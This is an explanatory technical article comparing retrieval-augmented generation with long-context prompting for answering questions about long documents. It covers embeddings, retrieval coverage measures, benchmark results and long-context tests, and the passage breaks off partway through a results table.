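# Retrieval-augmented generation versus long context windows for answering questions about long documents

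## Two ways to give a model a long document

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about documents they weren't trained on, such as a contract, a set of equipment manuals, or ten years of company accounts. They can do this reliably only if the relevant text is in their input. Developers have two main ways to put it there. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks out a few passages that look related to the question, and the model receives only those. With long-context prompting, the model receives the whole document or collection.

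Retrieval can miss a passage that the answer depends on. Long-context prompting gives the model the whole document, but each question costs more to answer, and the model has to find the few relevant sentences among hundreds of pages. Which method gives more correct answers depends on the documents, the questions and the model.

### Tokens and context windows

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Short, common words are usually one token each, while long or rare words are split into several. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *You don't need long context* that an English word averages about 1.33 tokens. The ratio varies with the text and the tokenizer.

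The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at one time. It has to hold the developer's instructions, the documents, the question, any earlier conversation, and usually the answer and any reasoning the model writes before it. A provider can run a model with a smaller window than its design allows, as Belcak and colleagues note, so the relevant limit is the one set by the service in use.

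*The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long, *The Lord of the Rings* 640,000 and *War and Peace* 753,000, according to the same source. Any one of them fits in a window of 1 million tokens. The *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, equates that window to about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial.

### Retrieval, step by step

In an invented example, an analyst has the annual reports of ten companies, each 30,000 tokens long, for a total of 300,000 tokens, or about 450 pages. The analyst wants to know how much debt the owner of Aldermoor's largest supplier carries. The answer requires facts from three reports: Aldermoor's lists Brackwell as its largest supplier, Brackwell's lists Corvane as its owner, and Corvane's gives the debt.

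A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires linking facts from two or more places. Such questions come up in ordinary work. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which compares RAG with long-context prompting on workshop machine manuals, gives the example of a worker whose robot took 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit was 200. To explain what happens next, an assistant has to connect the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behaviour and how the control system interprets both.

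A RAG system begins by cutting the collection into chunks, short passages that it can search and pass on separately. At 300 tokens per chunk, the ten reports make 1,000 chunks. The simplest programs cut after a fixed number of tokens, so a chunk can end mid-sentence.

An embedding model, a neural network usually much smaller than the one that writes the answer, then converts each chunk into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand, that represents the meaning of the text. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so "borrowings rose" and "debt increased" should have similar embeddings although they share no words. The system embeds the whole collection once and stores the 1,000 embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too.

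It then ranks the chunks by how closely their embeddings match the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and c the embedding of a chunk. The top of the fraction is their inner product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is higher when the two lists point in more nearly the same direction. With two-number lists, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A chunk at (12, 0) has an inner product of 36 with the question and a length of 12, so its similarity is 36/60, or 0.60.

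Some systems skip the division and rank by the inner product alone. The chunk at (12, 0) would then rank higher, 36 to 24, only because its list has a greater length. If the embedding model gives every list a length of 1, the two measures produce the same order. Other systems don't use embeddings and instead search for chunks that contain words from the question. Hamilton and colleagues tested this kind of keyword search alongside one based on meaning.

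Finally, the system gives the language model the question and the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. With k = 10, the model receives 3,000 tokens, or 1% of the collection. It can work out the answer from the reports only if those ten chunks contain all three facts.

That is less likely than it sounds, because the ranking measures similarity to the question, and a necessary passage may not be very similar to it. The analyst's question mentions Aldermoor, a supplier, an owner and debt, but not Brackwell or Corvane. All ten reports have a passage on debt, and nine of those passages are about the wrong company. Those nine are distractors, meaning text that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question.

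### The whole collection in the input

Long-context prompting needs no index, ranking or choice of k. The developer puts all 300,000 tokens into the model's input with the question. In Hamilton and colleagues' version, the program inserted the text of every manual in the same order for every question. If the collection fits in the window, every fact in it reaches the model.

Evidence still has to be selected when the model receives the full collection. Hamilton and colleagues observe that this job passes from the search program to the model's internal attention, which determines how much each input token counts while the model writes. For the analyst's question, the three chunks with the facts total 900 tokens, which is 30% of a successful RAG input and 0.3% of the full collection.

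Selectivity is a model's ability to find and use the relevant part of its input and ignore the rest. In many tests it weakens as the input grows, so researchers distinguish the context window from the effective context length, the input length up to which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard. A model may accept 1 million tokens but have a much shorter effective context length for a task such as the analyst's. The full collection is also a hundred times as long as the ten chunks, and the developer pays to process all of it with every question, although discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in cost.

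### Why retrieval came first

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation". The models it used could not take a long report as input. BERT, which made the embeddings, accepts at most 512 tokens, and BART, which wrote the answers, accepts about 1,000.

Lewis and colleagues built a system to answer general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia. They divided a December 2018 copy of the encyclopedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, embedded each chunk, and ranked the chunks by the inner product of their embeddings with the question's. In training, they retrieved 5 or 10 chunks per question. The system generated its answers with BART, which has 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google,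 their best version gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieval.

Their system combined the chunks in a way that has since become unusual. BART never had the retrieved chunks in front of it together. It processed the question with one chunk at a time, and the system then added up the resulting probabilities:

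p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(chunk | question) × p(answer | question, chunk)

The sum runs over the top-k chunks, and each chunk's weight, p(chunk | question), rises with its inner product. This works well when one passage contains the answer. It works poorly for the analyst because no single chunk connects Aldermoor to Corvane's debt. A variant computed the sum separately for each token of the answer, so different parts could draw on different chunks. RAG systems today normally put all k chunks into one input so the model can link them.

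Small context windows were only one reason to use retrieval. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that people can inspect the passages behind an answer, and that replacing the index updates the information the system uses without new training. Both advantages remain. Retrieval is also still necessary for very large collections. The 21 million chunks in their index come to roughly 2.8 billion tokens, about 2,800 times what a 1-million-token window can hold, so long-context prompting can't be used for a collection of that size.

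A document of a few hundred pages can now fit whole in some models' context windows. According to Hamilton and colleagues, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, commonly had a window of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, and GPT-4 at first had 8,000 or 32,000. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a window of 1.05 million tokens.

The leading models of late 2026 have stayed close to that figure:

- **Anthropic.** Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the company's strongest generally available model, released in November, a window of 1 million tokens. The model table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* has the same figure for the cheaper Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.
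- **OpenAI.** GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up at most 922,000, according to the software directory page TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The company's own page for the September predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has the same two limits.
- **Google.** Gemini 4 Argon has a window of about 1 million tokens for input, reasoning and answer together, as 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reported in October. A document of 900,000 tokens would leave it less than 150,000 for everything else.

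Context windows vary more among models with downloadable weights, which an organisation can run on its own machines. Belcak and colleagues list 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 1 million for GLM 5.2. The analyst's ten reports would fit in GLM 5.2 and in all the commercial models above, but not in MiniMax M2.7 or Kimi K2.6.

### The trade-off as a formula

Hamilton and colleagues use the term "epistemic accuracy" for answers that are correct because the necessary evidence was available and the model used it properly. Those two conditions translate into a simple approximation:

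P(correct) ≈ A × U

A is the chance that all the needed evidence is in the input. U is the chance that the model then uses it correctly, given the input's length. RAG usually has a lower A and a higher U than long-context prompting, which has an A of 1 whenever the collection fits in the context window.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds all the evidence for 75% of the analyst's questions and that the model, with only ten chunks to process, answers 95% of those correctly. RAG then answers 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 71% of the questions correctly. If the same model answers 80% correctly when given all 300,000 tokens, long-context prompting does better.

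RAG and long-context prompting also fail for different reasons. Out of 100 questions, RAG gets 25 wrong because of the search and about 4 wrong because of the model, so a better search could help it a great deal, but a better model would hardly help. Long-context prompting gets 20 wrong, all because of the model.

Fairly small changes would reverse the ranking. RAG would do better if the search found all the needed facts for more than 84% of questions, because 0.84 × 0.95 is about 0.80. That could easily happen if each question needed one fact instead of three. RAG would also do better if U for the full collection fell below 0.71, which might happen with a weaker model, a longer collection or more distractors. If the collection does not fit in the context window and a developer cuts off the last third, the chance that three randomly placed facts all remain is (2/3)³, or 0.30. Even with U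 at 0.80, the chance of a correct answer is then 0.24.

A developer also cannot set A and U independently. Retrieving 50 chunks instead of 10 raises A, but it lengthens the input and adds distractors, which tends to lower U.

The approximation treats every question with missing evidence as lost, and some of them are not. The model may know the answer from its training, especially if the documents are public. It may guess, and on a multiple-choice test with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Part of the evidence may also be enough. A model that receives the passages on Brackwell's owner and on Corvane's debt, but not the one that names Aldermoor's supplier, could still put forward the right figure. A fuller version adds a term for all of these:

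P(correct) = A × U + (1 − A) × G

G is the chance of a correct answer when some of the evidence is missing. Lewis and colleagues measured something close to this on Natural Questions, where their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. Some of those correct answers came from BART's memory, and some may have come from chunks that held clues without stating the answer. With G at 0.118, the hypothetical RAG system rises from 0.71 to 0.74, but it would need a G above 0.35 to pass 0.80. A large current model might reach that on well-known public facts, but seems unlikely to on a company's private files.

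U is the model's success rate on the questions for which the evidence reached it. A tester might instead give the model the right passages for every question and multiply that success rate by A. If the search tends to fail on harder questions, this product will understate the system's performance, because the questions for which the evidence reaches the model are easier than average.

The formula also weights all failures equally. An assistant that says it cannot find the supplier's owner scores zero, and so does one that confidently gives Aldermoor's own debt instead. An analyst can recover from a missing figure far more easily than from a wrong one.

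## How retrieval leaves out evidence, and how to measure it

When a RAG system answers without a passage it needed, the passage was usually in the index but ranked below the search cutoff, so the model never received it. Passages rank too low for several reasons, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

### Why needed passages rank low

Embeddings can match "borrowings rose" with "debt increased", but they do much worse when linking the question to the evidence requires outside knowledge. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ask which character in a story cannot eat Brandade. The evidence is a sentence in which Stuart mentions being vegan. Brandade is a salt cod dish, so the answer is Stuart, but the question and the sentence share no wording.

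*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on BRIGHT, a benchmark where the question may be a maths problem and the evidence a theorem that helps solve it. A small embedding model scored 19.6 out of 100 on BRIGHT and 55.8 on a collection of business documents, on a scale that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the difference in wording between questions and evidence may explain only part of the gap.

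A system also cannot search for some passages until it has found others. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where the author of *The Hobbit* was born. The passage with the birthplace is about Tolkien and may not mention the book, but a search on the original question keeps favouring passages about the book. The analyst in the earlier example has the same problem with Corvane, a name that is not in the question.

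Cutting a document into chunks separates the text from the title, author and date that identify it. A researcher might ask which metrics Smith et al. used, but the paragraph listing them doesn't contain the name Smith and resembles paragraphs in dozens of other papers. Losing the date causes a similar error. *How Contextual Embeddings and Hybrid Search Fix Retrieval Failures* (Jain, 2026) describes a system that returns a 2023 notice about a discontinued feature to someone asking about best practice in 2026.

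Pronouns lose their meaning in the same way. In one of Jain's examples, a chunk contains the sentence "This reduced latency by 60%", where "this" is a change of storage hardware described two paragraphs earlier, in another chunk. A search for the effect of the new storage may miss the sentence. If the search finds it, the model can't tell what reduced the latency. Many developers let neighbouring chunks overlap, for example by 50 tokens in chunks of 512. That repairs a sentence cut in half, but 50 tokens is only about 38 words, too few to reach back two paragraphs.

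Finally, k may be too small. If the analyst asks which of the ten companies has the most debt, answering requires ten passages, one from each report. With k = 10, even one irrelevant chunk in the top ten displaces one of those passages.

### Finding one passage and finding all of them

Any-evidence coverage is the share of questions for which the top-k includes at least one needed passage. All-evidence coverage is the share for which it includes every needed passage. All-evidence coverage is the A in the earlier formula, and it can be very low even when any-evidence coverage is very high.

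Suppose the search finds each of the m passages needed to answer a question with probability r, independently of the others. It finds all of them with probability r^m (all-evidence coverage) and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m (any-evidence coverage). For r = 0.8 and m = 3, all-evidence coverage is 51% and any-evidence coverage is 99%. If five passages are needed, all-evidence coverage falls to 33%. To find all three passages for 90% of questions, the search would need an r of about 0.97.

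Real searches don't find passages independently, because some questions have passages that are all easy to find and others have passages that are all hard to find. This raises all-evidence coverage for the same average r. If r is 1 for half the questions and 0.6 for the rest, the average is still 0.8, but the search finds all three passages for 61% of questions instead of 51%.

Papers often report these measures under other names. Huang and colleagues call all-evidence coverage "Full Recall@k". *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) reports any-evidence coverage as "Hits@k", which can be high even when retrieval misses some of the evidence for most questions. Plain "recall" usually means the average share of needed passages found, which lies between the two.

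All-evidence coverage is a harsh measure. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) points out that a search that misses one passage scores the same as one that misses them all, and that complete coverage doesn't show that the model drew the right conclusion. Even so, answers depend heavily on having most of the evidence. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific multi-hop questions, compared runs in which the retrieved text gave little support to the model's sentences. Accuracy was 66.7% when the system had found something on at least 80% of the linked facts, and 30.6% when it had found something on fewer. Some of that difference may be because questions with poor coverage are harder anyway.

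### Coverage on news articles

Banerjee and colleagues measured both kinds of coverage on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark built from 609 news articles totaling about 1.2 million tokens. They used its 2,255 answerable questions, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked the chunks with text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI embedding model.

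| k | Any-evidence coverage | All-evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

At k = 10, the search found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. For inference questions, where the answer has to be worked out from linked facts, it found every needed fact only 8% of the time. A smaller embedding model from the same company found every needed fact about as often at k = 10 (18%) and more often at k = 100 (79%), so a larger embedding model would not have helped. A better model for writing the answers would not have helped either, because it doesn't affect which facts the search finds.

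To see the effect on answers, Banerjee and colleagues drew a sample of 50 questions. All-evidence coverage at k = 10 was 28% in this sample, somewhat higher than in the full set. The search found 49.6% of the individual facts. If each fact were found independently at that rate, the evidence would be complete for 25% of two-fact questions and 12% of three-fact questions, so this simple formula gives a result fairly close to the observed 28%, but a little low.

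Three models then answered the sample questions and cited their evidence. In the long-context condition, they received about 58,000 tokens of whole articles. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Whole articles | RAG, k = 10 | RAG, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 66% |

The 26-to-34-point lead of long-context prompting over RAG comes from an unequal comparison. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the whole-article input always contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others, while RAG had to search all 609. The whole collection would not have fitted in most context windows, so someone would have had to choose the right articles first. The comparison does show how much an incomplete search can lower RAG's scores. When k rose to 200, all-evidence coverage in the sample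 reached 90% and much of the gap closed.

The models also gave more correct answers than there were questions with complete evidence. At k = 10, GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, though only 14 had complete evidence. It must therefore have answered at least 16 of the other 36 correctly, so G, the success rate with incomplete evidence, was at least 0.44. Those answers may have come from memory, guesswork, or retrieved passages that contained the missing fact but were not labelled as evidence.

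### A fairer test on scientific papers

For a second test, QASPER-MP, Banerjee and colleagues gave both methods the same 11 papers on language processing, one of which contained the answer. Each question identified that paper only by an author's surname or two or three words of the title, as a researcher might when searching. RAG passed on the top three paragraphs, either as a plain list or grouped under the titles and abstracts of their papers. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

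The table gives average grades on the 38 questions answerable from the papers. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly called these questions unanswerable.

| Model | Whole papers | RAG, listed | RAG, grouped | Refusals, whole papers | Refusals, RAG listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 13% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 | 13% | 32% |
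| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 | 16% | 39% |

All five models scored higher with whole papers than with the better RAG version, by 0.05 to 0.13. The sample is small, but the order was the same for three models with downloadable weights on 150 answerable questions, with gaps of 0.07 to 0.24. Three paragraphs is few, though, and retrieving more might have narrowed the gap.

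RAG did better on the sample's 12 questions that the papers could not answer. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.833 on them with listed paragraphs and 0.583 with whole papers. A model that receives no relevant paragraph tends to refuse, which is correct for these questions but wrong for answerable ones. Over all 50 questions, RAG's gains on the unanswerable questions nearly offset its losses on the rest, and RAG came out ahead for GPT-5. A tester who looked only at the overall average would miss that RAG refused up to two-fifths of the questions it should have answered.

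### Longer documents need a larger k

Longer documents require a system to retrieve more chunks to capture all the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues hid one or two evidence sentences in book text and recorded the smallest number of retrieved chunks, k, that captured all the evidence for every test question.

| Length of text (characters) | k for one sentence | k for two sentences | Retrieved characters, two sentences |
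|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 1,956 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 92 | 20,567 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 890 | 202,412 |

For two sentences, the system had to retrieve about 20% of the text at every document length. A developer who sets k = 10 on a short document and keeps that setting for a document 100 times as long will therefore lose most of the coverage.

The 20% figure is a worst case because it comes from the hardest question in the test. The sentence about the vegan character needed a much larger k than the others. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced "he has been vegan" with "being vegan", its similarity to the question rose slightly for most of the character names they tried, although the meaning stayed the same. In a large collection, differences that small can lower a passage's rank by many places. The two-sentence questions were also less direct, asking about Brandade instead of fish,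 so their wording accounts for some of the extra retrieval they needed.

### What one embedding can represent

Some failures might come from the embeddings themselves. A standard system stores one embedding per chunk, and the count of numbers in it, its dimension, limits which sets of chunks any question can bring to the top together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some question ranks exactly that set first, and scores each of its members at least 2γ above every other document. Then the dimension d must satisfy

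d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The bound follows from how many question embeddings fit in the space. For any two different sets, each contains a document the other lacks, and each set's question scores its own document at least 2γ above the other. Since all embeddings have length 1, the two question embeddings must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit. Each of the C(n, k) sets needs its own ball, so C(n, k) can be at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d.

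For the analyst's 1,000 chunks, with k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 23 dimensions. For a million chunks it is 52. Common embedding models have far more, so this limit does not explain failures on a few reports. Weller and colleagues list much higher requirements for larger sets, such as 425 dimensions for k = 100 and a million documents. But *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest achievable γ is about 1/(2√k). For k = 100 that is 0.05, so no number of dimensions could achieve the γ of 0.1 assumed in the 425 figure. The paper also proves that a dimension proportional to k × log(n/k) is enough to reach the largest γ, so the requirement grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

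Embedding models do badly on LIMIT, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. The best embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. Even when they searched only those 46 documents, no model reliably ranked both right documents in its top 20.

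Dimension can't be the whole reason, because Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated, for each question, an embedding that ranked the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal embeddings found at least 95% of the right documents. The embeddings that models produced for the questions rarely found more than 50%. The document embeddings could therefore support a good search, but the models' question embeddings didn't make use of them. It is unclear whether training can fix this, because Wikum and colleagues calculated the ideal embeddings from the known answers. They also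 built an artificial search task that a small network could do perfectly but that a broad class of training methods could not learn in a practical amount of time.

One alternative is to store several embeddings per document, typically one per token, and match each word of the question to the closest of them. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections this needs far less storage than single embeddings that give the same ranking. In Wikum and colleagues' test, after training on LIMIT questions, a multi-embedding model found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions, while a much larger single-embedding model found 6.8%.

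### Repairs and what they recover

Keyword search is good at matching exact names and part numbers, which embeddings can blur. BM25, the standard keyword method, gives more weight to rarer words, and its score on LIMIT was close to perfect. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Banerjee and colleagues found that BM25 alone needed a larger k than embeddings, 1,061 instead of 920 for two sentences in one of their million-character texts. These results favour running both searches and merging the rankings, so that either search can retrieve a chunk the other misses. Neither group tested the combination, so the results don't show how much it would help.

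A reranker is a model that processes the question and a chunk together and scores their relevance. It is too slow to run on a large collection, so developers apply it to the chunks a first search returns. In the same million-character text, a reranker with 8 billion parameters cut the k needed for two sentences from 920 to 149, and the retrieved text from about 217,000 characters to 21,000. When the question needed one sentence, the reranker ranked that sentence first at every length. This is the largest improvement Banerjee and colleagues measured. However, a reranker cannot recover a chunk that the first search left out. It also still compares each chunk with the original question, so a passage about Corvane's debt may score poorly.

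The fix that takes the least computation is to put the document's title at the start of every chunk before embedding it. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with about 281 papers and 200 QASPER-MP questions. The share of questions for which the top 10 chunks contained all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Average grades on answerable questions rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for four models and by 0.03 for a fifth. Grades were still 0.04 to 0.15 lower than when the models were given whole papers, although that input contained only 11 papers. A title does not explain what a word like "this" in a chunk refers to. Jain describes a method for that which takes more computation, in which a language model writes a short summary of the context for each chunk.

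Ammann and colleagues used a language model to split each question into simpler ones, then searched for each separately. For example, "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" becomes one question about Mars's moons and one about Venus's. On MultiHop-RAG, splitting raised any-evidence coverage at k = 4 by 4.4 points, and reranking alone raised it by 7.6. They did not report all-evidence coverage, which splitting should help most. On HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that need at least two passages, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 25.4% to 26.1% with splitting, 26.4% with reranking and 28.1% with both.

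Splitting a question works when all its parts are known at the start, as with Mars and Venus. It doesn't help the analyst, because no one can write the question about Corvane before learning that Corvane owns Brackwell. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) makes the same criticism of search plans fixed in advance. The direct solution is to have the model search again after each discovery.

Researchers have also tried to build the links between passages into the search. Huang and colleagues' QueryFlow links the people, places and things named in the documents and revises the representation of the question as it follows these links. It raised all-evidence coverage at k = 10 by an average of 8.4 points over comparison systems on four multi-hop datasets. In *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, Song and Lee (2026) score whole sets of passages instead of single ones. They found that the advantage of scoring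 sets grew with the number of steps between question and evidence.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, a developer needs a sample of realistic questions, with labels on every passage needed to answer each one. The labels should mark the exact text in the original document, not chunk numbers, so that they stay valid when the chunk size changes. With 50 questions, a measured coverage of 28% could reflect a true value from about 17% to 42%. With 200 questions, the margin shrinks to about 6 points either way.

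Many documents state the same fact in several places, so more than one set of passages may be enough to answer a question. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) lists 401 such sets for 34 questions and counts a question as covered when the top-k passages include all of at least one set. If only one set per question were labelled, a search that found a different one would be wrongly counted as a failure.

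The developer then runs the search once per question with a very large k and notes the rank of each needed passage. If the analyst's three passages rank 2nd, 14th and 61st, the search returns some of the evidence once k reaches 2, but all of it only once k reaches 61. All-evidence coverage at k is the share of questions whose lowest-ranked needed passage is at rank k or better. If those ranks are 3, 8, 14, 61 and 240 for five questions, coverage is 40% at k = 10, 60% at k = 20 and 80% at k = 100.

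Plotting these values against k shows which repair to try. If the curve climbs steeply just beyond the current k, the missing passages rank just below the cutoff, and a reranker or a somewhat larger k should capture them, though extra chunks can also distract the model. If the curve is nearly flat, the missing passages are far down the ranking, and the developer has to read some of the failures to see whether the cause is a lost title, different wording or a fact that depends on another. Plotting each type of question separately helps, because an average would have hidden the 8% for inference questions on MultiHop-RAG.

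If the system discards some retrieved chunks before the model receives them, the developer should also measure how often this removes needed evidence. *DetouR* (2026) separates the share of questions for which the search finds all the needed evidence from the share of those questions for which the system then keeps all of it. If these shares are 80% and 75%, the model receives all the needed evidence for 60% of questions.

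Each fix to retrieval should be tested on every kind of document in the collection. *RAGAL* (2026) trained the embedding model of a government agency's technical support assistant on past support tickets. This raised the average share of relevant tickets found in the top 10 from 66% to 85%, but lowered the share for documents from 88% to 85%. The developers noticed the drop only after they built a separate set of test questions for documents.

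## How much a model overlooks in a long input

When the whole document is in the input, a wrong answer means the model either missed the evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers measure how often this happens by putting known evidence into a long text and asking about it. Scores range from near-perfect to almost zero, depending on the evidence, the text around it and the wording of the question.

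### From planted sentences to real documents

In the easiest test, the needle in a haystack, a tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long text on other subjects and asks the model about it. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) inserted into essays by Paul Graham a sentence giving 12345 as the "special magic number" for a certain word, then asked for the number. The question repeats the needle's wording and nothing else in the essays concerns magic numbers, so the model can find the answer by matching words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about whole books, argues that a needle can hold only simple evidence and is easy to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

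RULER is a set of 13 harder tasks. Some add more magic numbers, so the model must pick the right one or list them all. Another scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and the model must name every variable that equals 12345. In others, it must find the most common words in a long list or answer a question from one paragraph among many unrelated ones.

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", is a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues that removes the wording shared by the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

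Of these tests, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* is the closest to ordinary work. It uses real documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and its questions require the model to extract information, combine it and reason about it. The analyst might ask a similar question, such as which of the ten companies increased its debt faster than its revenue. To answer, the model must find debt and revenue figures for two years in all ten reports, 40 numbers in total, and then calculate and compare the growth rates.

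A low score on real documents doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers have run separate experiments on length, wording, distractors and the position of the evidence.

### Position

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and several passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end and less accurate when it was in the middle. This became the best-known finding about long inputs, and many developers still put important text first or last because of it.

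Later results are mixed. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that moving the needle among 11 positions made no notable difference in tests of 18 models. In another test, models had to copy out up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple" with a single "apples" among them. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. Chroma makes software for searching documents, so it benefits from evidence against long inputs, but it published the code for its experiments.

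Position therefore seems to matter for some tasks and models but not others. Researchers are still trying to reduce its effect in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests a remedy on models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

### Distractors

Chroma also measured the effect of distractors. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. Chroma wrote four distractors: the best advice from a professor, the worst advice from the college classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the narrator no longer thought was the best.

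Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop grew with the length of the input, and some distractors caused a larger drop than others. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while OpenAI's models of the time more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Hsieh and colleagues ran a more extreme version on Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters. They filled the whole input with distractors by replacing the essays with other magic-number sentences. At 256,000 tokens, the model scored about 40 points lower than with ordinary filler. A collection of ten annual reports is more like this test than the one with essays, because each report has its own passages on debt, suppliers and owners. A developer who tests a model with unrelated filler will probably overestimate how well it handles such a collection.

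The models Chroma tested did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. Chroma has no explanation for this, but the result is another reason to test with real documents.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

On NoLiMa, small models fail at lengths far below their context windows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* reports that the unmodified Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, the same model still scored 75.4% at 32,000.

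Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in, so a model can fail without having overlooked anything. To separate missing knowledge from overlooked text, Chroma wrote eight needles that all answered the same question but varied in how closely their wording matched it. At short lengths, the stronger models did well with all eight. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that matched less closely.

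Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa to compare a direct and an indirect question about the same needle. For example, if the needle is that Stuart is vegan, the direct question is which character cannot eat fish-based meals, and the indirect one is which character cannot eat Brandade, a salt cod dish. The table shows the share of correct answers for texts of 10,000 and 1 million characters (the latter is roughly 240,000 tokens).

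| Model | Direct, 10,000 | Direct, 1 million | Indirect, 10,000 | Indirect, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
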